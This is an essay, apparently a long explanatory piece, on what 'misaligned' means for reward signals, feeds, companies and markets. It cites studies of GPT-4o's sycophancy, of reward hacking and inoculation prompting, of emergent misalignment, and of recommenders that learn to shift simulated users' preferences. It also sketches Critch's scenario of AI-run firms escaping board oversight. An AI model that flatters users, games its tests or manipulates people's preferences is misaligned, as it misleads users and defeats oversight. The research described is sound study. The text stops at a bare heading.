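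OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals cover qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights affect the result, as the weights in X's ranking formula do. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In OpenAI's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably increased the shift toward sycophancy.

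Under a rule quoted in *All of Ofer's Comments + Replies*, a forum user's comment page, a failure is outer misalignment if the feedback on the actual training data was bad, and inner misalignment if the feedback was good but the program still generalized badly. When a man writes that he is about to quit his job in a rage and gives a thumbs-up to a reply that cheers him on, a signal that rewards the reply is bad feedback. The rule doesn't depend on motives, so GPT-4o's sycophancy looks like outer misalignment whether or not the model wanted to please anyone.

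The evidence for this diagnosis is limited. OpenAI's account includes no weights, no measure of sycophancy before and after the update, and no comparison with a model trained without the new signal. OpenAI says each change had looked beneficial on its own, so the thumbs signal may have been harmful only in combination with the other changes. OpenAI also found that ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, which isn't a fault in the reward.

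The tests before release failed for a related reason. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also tried the new version with a small number of users, who seemed to like it, judging by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between answers and their patterns of use. But a model that training has pushed towards getting thumbs-up will tend to do well on a test that relies partly on those ratings. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

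So the reward was one fault among several. A better launch test could have kept the model from the public even with the same reward, though a better reward might have made that test unnecessary. It would be reasonable to call the whole procedure misaligned with users' interests. When a reader asked Hubinger whether "outer alignment" could apply to a training process, he similarly preferred to call a whole training process simply "aligned", and reserved "outer alignment" for the objective and its surroundings. OpenAI promised steps to "realign the model's behavior", which applies the word to the result of training.

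### The same reward with a different prompt

Locating the fault is harder when the same reward can produce very different models. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task. For example, a model might write a program that passes the given tests but fails on any other input.

In 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues studied the effects of reward hacking in reinforcement learning environments that Anthropic uses to train its products. Hubinger reports in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that reward hacking in training was enough to make models badly misaligned in other ways, without anyone intending it. MacDiarmid's team then tried "inoculation prompting", which changes the training prompts so that the bad behaviour seems acceptable, for instance by telling the model that reward hacking is allowed. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional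 misalignment* that this substantially reduced the wider misalignment.

The new prompt changed the model's input but not how the grader scored its answer, so a program that cheated on the tests could still get full marks. If "misaligned" means that the reward favors something its designers don't want, the reward was as misaligned as before. If it means that the reward tends to produce misaligned models, then whether the reward is misaligned depends on a sentence in the prompt.

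A defender of outer alignment could reply that the two cases have different objectives. If the grader rewards cheating, the reward conflicts with a prompt that asks for working code, but not with one that permits cheating. The developers have removed that conflict by changing the prompt instead of the reward. This seems right, but the reward still conflicts with what customers want, since they need code that works. The reply also supports the view in *formal inner alignment prospectus* that one can't judge an objective apart from the data.

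Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) found in *Inoculation Prompting* that the method also works when a model learns by copying examples. Models were less likely to cheat unprompted if their training prompts had explicitly asked for code that passes only the given tests. Prompts that brought out more of the bad behaviour before training gave better protection. One explanation is that if a prompt already makes a model cheat, the model's general habits need to change less to match the examples.

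### Experiments on framing

Dubiński and colleagues examined how far such changes of framing can be trusted. They too trained models on examples to copy, not with rewards. Earlier work by Jan Betley and others had shown that a model trained to give insecure code to people who hadn't asked for it may go on to praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice. Models trained to give the same code to people who had asked for it for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class, seemed normal. Both sets of training examples contained identical answers, and only the requests differed.

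Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the second kind of data seven times. They asked each resulting model eight open-ended questions, such as how to make money quickly, 100 times each, and had other models judge the answers. Almost none of the answers were misaligned, but when they surrounded the same questions with remarks about preparing materials for a class, 7.1 percent were on average. Models trained on secure code gave almost no misaligned answers with or without these remarks. GPT-4o, trained on the same insecure code, gave misaligned answers only 0.3 percent of the time with the classroom remarks. The same examples and type of training therefore had much worse effects on one model than on another.

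They also tried a setup closer to Anthropic's, in which a model learns from its own answers. They told GPT-4.1 to answer trivia questions wrongly and everything else truthfully, then trained it on its own wrong answers with that instruction still in place. The trained model behaved well when given no instruction or a harmless one. When they repeated the original instruction, 11.6 percent of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6 percent when it had learned from another model's wrong answers. A test on a different model found much less benefit from training a model on its own answers.

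Anyone who judges a loss function by the models it produces has to decide how to test those models for misalignment, because a developer who runs only a standard test can wrongly conclude that the training was harmless. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. In the standard test, fewer than 0.4 percent of its answers were misaligned, even when insecure code made up 90 percent of the examples. When the prompt asked it to format its answer as a piece of Python code, 25 percent were misaligned.

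*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that had been taught an invented word for the setting in which bad behaviour was expected. Every prompt that used the word made misaligned answers more common after the models were trained on risky advice, but not before. Without the word, this training was harmless in most settings.

Dubiński and colleagues call some of their training data "misaligned", meaning that a model trained only on that data becomes broadly misaligned by the standard test. Data can be misaligned in this sense just as food can be unhealthy, and the definition answers Turner's demand to know what to expect. But the classroom data isn't misaligned on this definition, because models trained on it pass the standard test. It would count as misaligned under the test with classroom remarks, at least for GPT-4.1.

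### When the product is only a predictor

Hubinger's test depends on what the best models are trying to do, but some of them may not be trying to do anything. He argues in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that training on prediction alone should produce "a predictor, not an agent", however far developers take it. At the start of 2024 he estimated a 5 to 10 percent chance that this stage of training would cause a catastrophic problem by itself. By late 2025 he had lowered his estimate to between 1 and 5 percent, because much larger models had still not become agents at this stage.

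If he is right, his test gives an odd result. A perfect predictor of web pages isn't trying to do what we want, because it isn't trying to do anything, so the loss function that produced it is not outer aligned at optimum, and neither is a loss function for forecasting rain. Christiano's looser definition of misalignment had the same problem, since it counted a stone as misaligned. One could say that the test doesn't apply to predictors, but then it can't support the claim by Ouyang and colleagues that the language modelling objective is misaligned.

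The 2019 definition can support calling a loss function misaligned, because it compares the loss function with what people intend and doesn't consider the model's motives. Suppose many web pages repeat a false belief about vaccines. A model that predicts web pages more accurately will repeat the belief more faithfully, so on questions about vaccines a lower loss makes the model less helpful, which is an objective mismatch. But better prediction may make the model more helpful for translation, so calling the language modelling objective misaligned is too sweeping without saying what people will use the model for.

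One critic of the "at optimum" definition tested it on an image classifier, a program that labels pictures. The critic asked whether the loss function would still be outer aligned if someone swapped the labels in the training data, so that the program learned to call dogs cats and cats dogs, and whether it would be if the labels called some people gorillas. The critic thought that answering yes to both would make the concept meaningless, while answering no to both would mean the original labels weren't aligned either, because someone could always have chosen better categories.

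Objective mismatch avoids this dilemma. If the labels are swapped, a program that does better on the loss tells more dog owners that they have cats, which makes it less useful to them. With the original labels, a program that does better on the loss is more useful, even if someone could think of better categories. People would not necessarily regret a program doing well on a loss function just because that function could be improved.

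Predictors raise another difficulty if their predictions change what happens next. A participant in the same discussion worried that a system might get the lowest loss by making predictions that lead people to make the world more predictable. A feed could easily make its users more predictable. If it shows a man only football, it may soon be able to predict almost everything he does there, since he can only watch football or leave.

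Ordinary training on last week's records doesn't reward this directly, because the model's predictions can't change what the man did last week. But suppose the company tests several versions of the predictor on different groups of users and keeps the one with the lowest loss after a month. It might then select a version that has narrowed people's habits, even though no model planned to and no engineer asked for it. The loss formula would be the same in both cases, and the mismatch would come only from how the company used it.

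## Whether recommenders, companies and markets really lack agency

Both sides of the argument over whether feeds can be misaligned mostly assume that nothing in a feed pursues a goal. If they are wrong, even people who reserve "misaligned" for agents could apply the word to some feeds. Whether they are wrong depends on what counts as an agent.

### A thin definition and a causal one

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, call something that interacts with its environment an agent whenever it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. For example, a driver who sees someone walking straight towards a crossing can infer that the person wants to cross, which is quicker than working out where their legs will go next. By this definition, businesses, universities and governments are agents, and so are many AI systems. There is no sharp boundary, and the same robot can be an agent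 while it is working and a piece of metal when its owner scraps it. Korinek and Balwit call their definition shallow but think it is good enough for their purposes.

A recommender system easily counts as an agent under Korinek and Balwit's definition. In one of their examples, a man called Mark builds a recommender to maximize engagement, finds out that it has made politics much more polarized, and leaves it running. Korinek and Balwit say that the system pursued and achieved its assigned goal. They call this a failure of "social alignment", meaning alignment with the goals of society, as opposed to "direct alignment" with the goals of whoever operates the system.

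This kind of agency is weak, though, because whether the feed is an agent would depend on who is describing it. "It wants people to comment" is a useful description for a user who can't see the code, but an engineer who knows the ranking formula could use the formula instead and lose nothing.

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) offer a definition that depends less on the observer. Roughly, agents are systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit would choose another price if it knew its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock may be the right size to block a pipe, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

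Kenton and colleagues illustrate the idea with a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. Some cheese has a 90 percent chance of being in the right-hand square and a 10 percent chance of being in the left-hand one. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses only 75 percent of the time and otherwise slips the other way. Its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it chooses right and 0.3 if it chooses left.

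Now suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse goes the way it chooses only 25 percent of the time. Choosing left now gives it the 0.7 chance of reaching the cheese. A real mouse that had time to learn about the ice would start choosing left, even though the cheese is still probably on the right. A clockwork mouse that always tried to go right would have done equally well on the original ice, but it wouldn't adapt.

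Whether something counts as an agent can depend on where one draws the boundary of the system. Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still turn the heater on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone is not an agent. But its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat together with the process that created it as an agent. They treat reinforcement learning the same way. The training process is an agent, but the policy it produces (the rule for choosing actions) generally isn't, because it stops adapting when training ends.

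### Applying the causal test to a click predictor

If a company trains a click predictor once and never updates it, the predictor fails the causal test. When people grow tired of quarrels and stop clicking on them, it will still give quarrels high scores. If the company instead retrains it every week on new records, those scores will soon fall and the feed will show fewer quarrels. The feed together with its retraining therefore passes the test, at least for clicks.

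Suppose a feed shows quarrels because they get clicks, and that reading them also makes people ruder to their neighbours a year later, without changing what they click on. If quarrels made people kinder instead, the retrained feed would show the same posts. On the causal definition, the feed and its retraining can therefore be said to pursue clicks, but not rudeness.

It can be hard to tell which effects a recommender responds to. Some researchers had suggested rewarding a recommender for clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of real clicks, so that it would gain nothing by changing the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that whether this works depends on where the model comes from. Companies commonly train such models on past clicks, so if people began to respond differently to recommended content, the model would change, and so would the recommendations. Kenton and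 colleagues say that one could interpret this as the recommender influencing people in a goal-directed way, which the design was supposed to prevent.

### Russell's claim about predictable users

In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, Stuart Russell argued that an algorithm designed to maximize clicks can get more of them by making people more predictable, not just by showing them what they like, because it is easier to find things that predictable people will click on. He added that people with extreme political views tend to be more predictable, so the algorithm may push people towards extremes.

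*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) presents Russell's worry as being about recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize rewards over time. Unlike a click predictor trained on past records, a recommender that learns from total clicks over a month can learn to show someone an article they will probably ignore if that makes them more likely to click on later ones.

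Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, showed that programs can also learn such behaviour even when their training doesn't seem to reward future results. Their programs had to predict two random numbers, each zero on average, so the best prediction was zero for both. But if a program predicted more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other would stop varying at the next step and become easier to predict. Programs that learned in the ordinary way didn't learn this trick. The researchers then trained many programs side by side, and at intervals replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. When the population was large, the programs often learned the trick, although the loss function hadn't changed.

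In another test, a program played a game against its own previous move. Defecting always earned it half a point more in the current round but lowered its next reward by a whole point. Krueger and colleagues set the program to maximize only its current reward, so it should have defected. With a standard method called Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action brings, it still cooperated 80 to 90 percent of the time in three runs out of five. The program usually repeated its last move, so it tended to cooperate in rounds where it was benefiting from having just cooperated. Its estimates therefore credited the current move with reward that came from the previous one. An observer might have mistaken the resulting cooperation for an investment in future reward.

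Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site where seeing an article made readers more interested in its topic, and readers who disliked what they saw visited less. Copying the best of 20 recommenders produced more accurate predictions than ordinary training, but it also changed readers' interests faster and further. The extra change appeared only among recommenders more than 60 percent accurate. Moving the programs between different copies of their environment, so that none of them could benefit from its own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the two simple tests but didn't work well on the simulated news site.

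This is good evidence that a company could select for changes in its users by repeatedly keeping the models that predict best. It doesn't show that any company has done so, and Krueger and colleagues stress that they built the shifting interests into the simulation.

### Recommenders that change their simulated users

Kasirzadeh and Evans tested a recommender that does learn from the long-term effects of its recommendations. It made 30 recommendations to each simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. One left-wing user, for example, began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. Whenever the recommender showed users an article from the opposing side, they became more likely to click on articles from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule loosely on research suggesting that exposure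 to opposing views on social media can increase polarization.

The recommender, which used Q-learning, developed a three-stage strategy. For roughly the first quarter of the session, it showed users on the left a mixture of centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed their politics. In the second quarter, it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked on but which moved them further left. For the rest of the session, it mostly showed them left-wing articles, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse to users on the right. Articles from either side had no such effect on centrists, and the recommender mostly showed them what they already liked.

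Kasirzadeh and Evans propose a test for this behaviour, which they call exploiting user tampering. The test compares the policy that the recommender learned with the one that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later preferences. If the two policies ever recommend different things, the recommender exploits user tampering. This is the causal test applied to the effect of recommendations on later preferences. The recommender treats partisans and centrists differently, which suggests that it would count as exploiting user tampering.

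The recommender gained surprisingly little from the tampering. A crude alternative, which recommended at random for the first third of the session and then stuck with whichever source had done best, earned similar rewards. But when Kasirzadeh and Evans repeated the training, the recommender kept learning the manipulative strategy. A company whose recommender manipulates people can't assume that manipulation is necessary to get their clicks.

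Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, compared a recommender that learned from long-term engagement with a myopic one that considered only the next choice. Their simulated users chose less randomly when they held certain preferences, so a recommender could increase engagement by encouraging those preferences. The long-term recommender achieved an engagement score of 7.49, against 5.71 for the myopic one. When Carroll and colleagues scored the same recommendations by users' initial preferences, however, the myopic recommender scored 1.99 and the long-term one −0.08. The long-term recommender had increased engagement by changing users' preferences to favor recommendations that would have had no value to them at the start.

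The myopic recommender moved its users in the same direction, though less far. A recommender can therefore change people's preferences without being an agent that pursues the change. Carroll and colleagues also penalized the long-term recommender for moving users away from their original preferences and from those they would have developed with random recommendations. This lowered its engagement score by about 30 percent, to 5.28, and raised its score as judged by users' original preferences to 6.21.

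All three studies used artificial tasks or simulated users. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a setting where the long-term recommender would act on its incentive to change preferences, and that not every real setting will be like this. In 2022 they wrote that nobody had measured how often recommenders manipulate preferences in practice. The simulations therefore support a conditional version of Russell's claim. If a recommender learns from long-term engagement, and if it can change people in ways that increase engagement, it may learn to do so.

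If any recommender is literally trying to do something, it is this kind. It is hard to describe what Kasirzadeh and Evans's program did without saying that it showed people articles they disliked *in order to* get more clicks later. If it was trying to do that, Christiano's definition could apply to it, and a critic could call it misaligned with its users, though perhaps not with an operator who wanted clicks. But it probably didn't plan in Carlsmith's sense, because Q-learning doesn't need a model of the users. The simulation also gave it no way to stop people from changing its reward.

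### Companies as group agents

A recommender is only part of the company that runs it, and many people find it more natural to say that the company wants something than that the recommender does. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit defend this way of speaking about companies in their 2011 book *Group Agency*. On their account, an agent has representations of how things are and motivations that specify how things should be, and it can act to change things when the two don't match. These conditions are modest enough that List and Pettit's first example is a small robot that moves around a table and sets fallen cylinders upright. A group is an agent if its members are organized so that the group as a whole meets the conditions.

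List and Pettit show that a group's beliefs can't always be whatever most of its members believe. Suppose that a bank's three directors agree to abolish its sales targets if complaints are rising and the targets are unrealistic.

| | Are complaints rising? | Are the targets unrealistic? | Should the bank abolish them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
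| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority votes are inconsistent even though each director's views are consistent. To have a consistent position, the bank has to reject the majority's answer to at least one question. List and Pettit conclude that an organized group's attitudes can differ from those of its members, and that talk of group agents is therefore more than shorthand for talk about individuals. Jensen and Meckling warned against treating a firm as a person with intentions, so they would presumably resist this conclusion. But they were objecting to the idea that a firm has one simple set of motives, and List and Pettit agree that a group's attitudes depend on how its members are organized.

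Wells Fargo, an American bank, illustrates this account. The bank pressed its branch staff to sell each customer as many products as possible, with the slogan "eight is great". It was easier to count sales than to tell whether customers wanted them, and many employees met their targets by opening accounts that nobody had asked for. In September 2016 the bank agreed to pay $185 million in penalties. It had dismissed about 5,300 employees over five years. It estimated that up to two million accounts might be unauthorized, and later raised that estimate to 3.5 million.

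Wells Fargo meets List and Pettit's conditions fairly easily. Its reports represented how many products each household had, its leaders had decided to sell more, and the bank could hire, dismiss and pay people to achieve this. But it doesn't follow that the bank was trying to open false accounts. The accounts brought in little money directly, and the bank at first identified only about $2.6 million in fees to refund. An investigation by its independent directors found that the board learned how many employees the bank had dismissed only when the 2016 settlement became public. Thousands of employees knew about the false accounts, but one could argue that the bank itself didn't know about them.

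In a $3 billion settlement in 2020, however, Wells Fargo admitted that senior managers in its retail division had known about sales abuses such as unauthorized accounts as early as 2002. The bank kept its sales targets for branch staff for years while the harm to customers continued, then abolished them within a month of its 2016 settlement. It seems to have responded much more to its own financial costs than to that harm.

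Even if a company is an agent, it may not intend the harm it does. At Wells Fargo, the number of products sold rose without a matching gain for the customers or, in the end, the owners. This was an objective mismatch whether or not the bank as a whole was an agent. If the retail division's managers tolerated the practice because it made their results look good, they also had a more ordinary conflict of interest with the customers.

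### Are companies a kind of AI?

In December 2017 two science fiction writers compared companies with the dangerous AI systems feared in the technology industry. Chiang argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017) that a machine which pursues one goal regardless of the consequences resembles an ordinary technology company. He thought billionaires who worried about such machines had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image". Boing Boing's *Ted Chiang* quotes his complaint that society did nothing to ensure that the goals of Facebook and Amazon were "aligned with the public good". In a talk that month, Charles Stross called corporations "slow AI" and used their history to guess how AI might develop.

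In Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), the psychiatrist Scott Alexander accepted that there is a real likeness between companies and future AI systems. He described both as "non-human optimizers", along with evolution, which optimizes for reproduction, and politics, which optimizes for getting elected. Facebook "knows" that people enjoy spending time with friends offline, because its people know this, but it has no incentive to use that knowledge.

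Alexander rejected the conclusion that fears about AI are absurd. He wrote that a fusion power plant's resemblance to a star doesn't mean nobody will ever build one. He also argued that philosophers and scientists raised these fears before Silicon Valley took them up. Some of his readers replied that Chiang was writing about capitalism, and used AI only to make capitalism's dangers vivid.

Digitopoly's *Ted Chiang gets a ton of economics wrong* (2017) also objected that if Chiang wanted to show that people's fear of AI only reflects their beliefs about corporate power, he should have argued that this power is exaggerated. He argued instead that technology companies really are out of control. If they are, the comparison is a reason to take the danger from AI more seriously.

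Stross's version avoids this problem because he didn't use the comparison to dismiss worries about AI. One of Alexander's readers defended it by arguing that neither a company nor a computer has the emotions that shape human thinking. Another had come to think that singling out corporations takes a lot of motivated reasoning, and a third pointed out that every economic system has badly aligned incentives.

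Comparing companies with AI systems is helpful for thinking about agency, since both can pursue a measure that no individual cares about. But a company has to act through people, who can refuse, resign or talk to a journalist. At Wells Fargo, employees complained and a newspaper reported on the pressure to sell nearly three years before the settlement. The complaints and reporting had no effect for a long time, but a recommender has no employees inside it who could complain.

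### Processes that outlast their participants

A market has no board that anyone could dismiss. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, published in March 2021, the AI researcher Andrew Critch proposed the term "robust agent-agnostic process" for a process that arises among many agents and isn't very sensitive to which of them carries out which part. Critch's most obvious examples are wars and economies. A war usually goes on after a general resigns, and another baker will sell the bread if one closes.

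Critch imagined a future in which companies hand their management over to AI systems. At first, each board meets regularly with its automated chief executive to check that the company is still doing what the board wants. The meetings slow the company down, so the board gives them up to keep pace with its rivals. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to agree to stop. The companies increasingly produce things for each other. Eventually they use up resources that people need to survive, such as farmland and drinking water, though no single human or machine is responsible for this.

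A critic asked how this could happen if each system was really aligned with its owners. Shareholders don't want to run out of drinking water, so at some point an aligned chief executive would surely tell them what was going on. The critic thought the story rested on an unstated assumption that the individual systems were misaligned. Critch replied that he saw alignment as a matter of degree. Each system might be very well aligned given the competition it faced, but each small concession to that competition would still make things a little worse. Small losses can compound into a large one, just as 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero.

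Großmann similarly argues in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that individually aligned systems can form problematic collectives. He cites a 2026 study by Shen and colleagues in which organizations of several AI agents became better at achieving their goals but less aligned. The critic could accept all this and still doubt Critch's story, because it requires every company to fail to reach an agreement that would save its owners' lives. The story is more plausible for slower and less visible harms.

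Is a market itself an agent? The thin definition sometimes allows it, because "the market wants cheaper batteries" can be a useful summary of what thousands of firms are about to do. The causal test gives different answers for different effects. If customers become more sensitive to price, prices fall. But suppose scientists discovered that carbon dioxide warms the climate twice as much as they had thought. Unless governments or customers reacted, an economy in which pollution is free would burn almost as much coal as before. Each firm adapts to whatever affects its own profits, and nothing adapts to the effects that no firm pays for. (Kenton and colleagues note that the choice of variables and the level of detail can affect whether their method finds an agent.)

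List and Pettit's conditions for agency are harder for a market to meet than for a bank. Prices arguably represent how scarce things are, but a market, like a crowd, has no goals of its own to compare them with and no procedure for deciding what to do.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues can call economies, cultures and states misaligned without showing that they are agents, because their definition of alignment concerns only how far people get what they want. They think today's societies are fairly well aligned, partly because people influence them deliberately through means such as voting and choosing what to buy. They think the more important reason is that economies, cultures and states can't function without human work.

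Someone in a rich country can reliably buy a cup of coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas provide it, mostly to earn money, and the customer can pay because they do useful work too. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60 percent for over a century. If AI did most of the work, most people would lose the income that makes it profitable to serve them. States that taxed AI companies instead of workers would have less reason to listen to their citizens. Harmful ideologies have so far been limited by their need for living followers, but they might not be if AI systems could spread them.

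None of this requires an AI system to seek power or a market to acquire a new goal. A market that keeps producing whatever buyers will pay for serves most people while they have money to spend, but it might serve them badly if they didn't. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish a milder outcome, in which people are comfortable but have little influence, from one in which they can't afford land, energy or food. They think either would be hard to reverse, since companies that gained economic power could use it to change laws and public opinion. Making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent either outcome.

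Parts of this forecast are open to doubt. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for assuming, openly or not, that AI will keep improving without interruption. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that governments could redistribute income, but argue that this would leave people dependent on institutions that no longer needed them. Anyone who rejects their use of "misaligned" can restate the argument by saying that economies may stop providing what people want.

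The main cases come out as follows under the three definitions.

| Case | Useful to describe as pursuing a goal | Would act differently if its actions had different effects | List and Pettit's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Click predictor that nobody retrains | Rarely, if one knows the formula | No | No, it has predictions but no motivations |
| Feed with regular retraining | Yes | Yes for clicks, not for effects that leave clicks unchanged | Doubtful, unless one includes the company |
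| Recommender that has finished learning from long-term use | Yes | Generally no | Perhaps, much like the robot with the cylinders |
| The same recommender together with its training | Yes | Yes, possibly including effects on users' preferences | Perhaps |
| Company such as Wells Fargo | Yes | Yes, at least for effects on its own income and reputation | Yes |
| Market or whole economy | Sometimes | Yes for prices, not for harms that nobody pays for | No |

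## What measurements show about engagement and what users want

On readings of "misaligned" that don't require motives, a feed can be misaligned with its users whether or not any part of it counts as an agent. Whether a real feed is misaligned then depends on how it does by a chosen standard as it gets better at attracting engagement. The standard could be what users say they want, their wellbeing, or how hostile they feel towards political opponents. Researchers have run several large experiments on these questions, and the results are more mixed than most complaints about feeds suggest.

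### Why clicks do not reveal welfare

People may stay longer after a change to their feed without liking the new version better, so a company that wants its users to be happy can't judge the change by time spent alone. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) illustrates this with a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, but the guest may be hoping that someone will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

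Their model gives each user an impulsive side (system 1) and a reflective side (system 2). They treat system 2's preferences as what the user really wants. While system 2 is interested, each video is worth v to the user on average, but to watch it the user gives up W, the value of whatever else they could be doing. After each video, system 2 is still interested with probability q. Once it has lost interest, the user would like to leave, but each video has a probability p of hooking system 1, and then the user watches another without really deciding to. These extra videos are worth nothing to the user, who still gives up W for each one.

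On average, system 2 stays interested for 1/(1 − q) videos, and system 1 then adds p/(1 − p) more. The expected number of videos per visit, T, and the expected benefit to the user, S, are therefore

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, the user doesn't open the app at all.

Suppose W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.8, so that system 2 stays interested for five videos. The company tries videos that are harder to stop watching, which raises p. Kleinberg and his colleagues consider one case where nothing else changes and another where these videos are also more enjoyable. The last column of the table shows the second case, with v = 2 + 0.8p.

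| Chance of hooking system 1 (p) | Videos per visit (T) | Benefit if v stays at 2 | Benefit if v rises with p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 0.75 | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 | 4.2 |

If v stays at 2, each extra video slightly reduces the user's benefit. The benefit reaches zero at ten videos per visit, and if p rises any further, the user quits. A company that looked only at the length of visits would see engagement climb and then collapse without warning. If v rises with p, engagement and benefit increase together until p = 0.5. After that the benefit falls, but engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.9, when visits average nearly 14 videos and the benefit is again zero.

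The company can't tell from the length of visits which case it is in. With v = 2, an average of eight videos could come from p = 0.75 and q = 0.8, which gives a benefit of 2, or from p = 0 and q = 0.875, which gives a benefit of 8 because the user was interested the whole time.

Kleinberg and his colleagues assume that the company wants to maximize its users' welfare. The mismatch arises only because the company can observe engagement (T) but not welfare (S), so kinder managers wouldn't help unless they also found something better to measure. The model also assumes that users' reflective preferences determine their welfare, and someone who thinks an idle evening of videos needs no justification might disagree.

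Users who try to correct a feed by ignoring whatever tempts them may have to do so often. Shirali (2025), in *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, works out what this would take. In one example, a person at work opens a music app to hear calm music but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. If the singer's songs keep this listener on the app for ten minutes at a time and calm music for four, an algorithm that maximizes listening time will keep playing the singer unless the listener turns down more than 60 percent of those songs, giving up music they would have enjoyed.

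Shirali proves that users can steer such an algorithm only if they plan far enough ahead, and that otherwise they end up serving its objective. Adding a button for showing disinterest, even one that is slightly annoying to use, greatly reduces how far ahead they need to plan. So although people could retrain their feeds and mostly don't, this is weak evidence that they are content with them.

### Asking Twitter users

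A more direct approach is to ask people about the posts they see. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers gathered the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets, mixed in random order, and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

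Overall, users slightly preferred the tweets the algorithm chose, by 0.06 standard deviations. (If ratings followed a bell curve, a shift of that size would move a tweet from the middle of the range to about the 52nd percentile.) But they rated the political tweets it chose 0.18 standard deviations lower than the political tweets in the chronological set, enough to move a tweet from the middle to about the 43rd percentile on the same assumption.

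The tweets the algorithm selected were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and expressed more hostility towards the reader's political opponents or allies. After reading them, people felt angrier and somewhat happier, and their opinion of their political opponents was worse by 0.17 standard deviations.

Twitter's internal tests had already shown that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. For tweets in general, the algorithm therefore increased both engagement and stated preference, although preference rose very little, so there was no objective mismatch. There was a mismatch for political tweets, because the ranking that did better on engagement did worse by what users said they wanted. The evidence for this is slightly indirect, because Twitter's tests measured time spent on the whole feed, not on political tweets alone.

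Milli and colleagues looked at only ten tweets from each timeline at one moment, and rating tweets in a survey isn't much like scrolling past them. Their participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats.

### Ranking by what people say they want

If ranking by clicks is the problem, a feed could rank posts by users' stated preferences instead. Milli and colleagues simulated this by selecting the ten tweets each person most wanted to see from the twenty or so they had rated. These tweets expressed more happiness and less anger than the algorithm's selection, and they were less partisan.

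However, hostile tweets became rarer almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the reader's own party, while attacks on the other party were about as common as before. A feed could therefore please its users by this standard without improving their view of their opponents. The researchers avoided most of this problem when they broke ties between equally wanted tweets in favour of those without hostility, though they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from.

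Evidence from live feeds ranked this way is thin. Meta's test on Reels comes close, but its survey covered only how well a video matched the viewer's interests. In January 2026, Solheim and Wang registered a laboratory experiment (*Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*) that compares the types of content people say they want with what they then watch in short simulated feeds. In an earlier field experiment, they found that algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity. The two topics are close enough for a predictor to connect them, but someone looking for body positivity may be trying to avoid weight-loss content.

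### Switching the algorithm off and on

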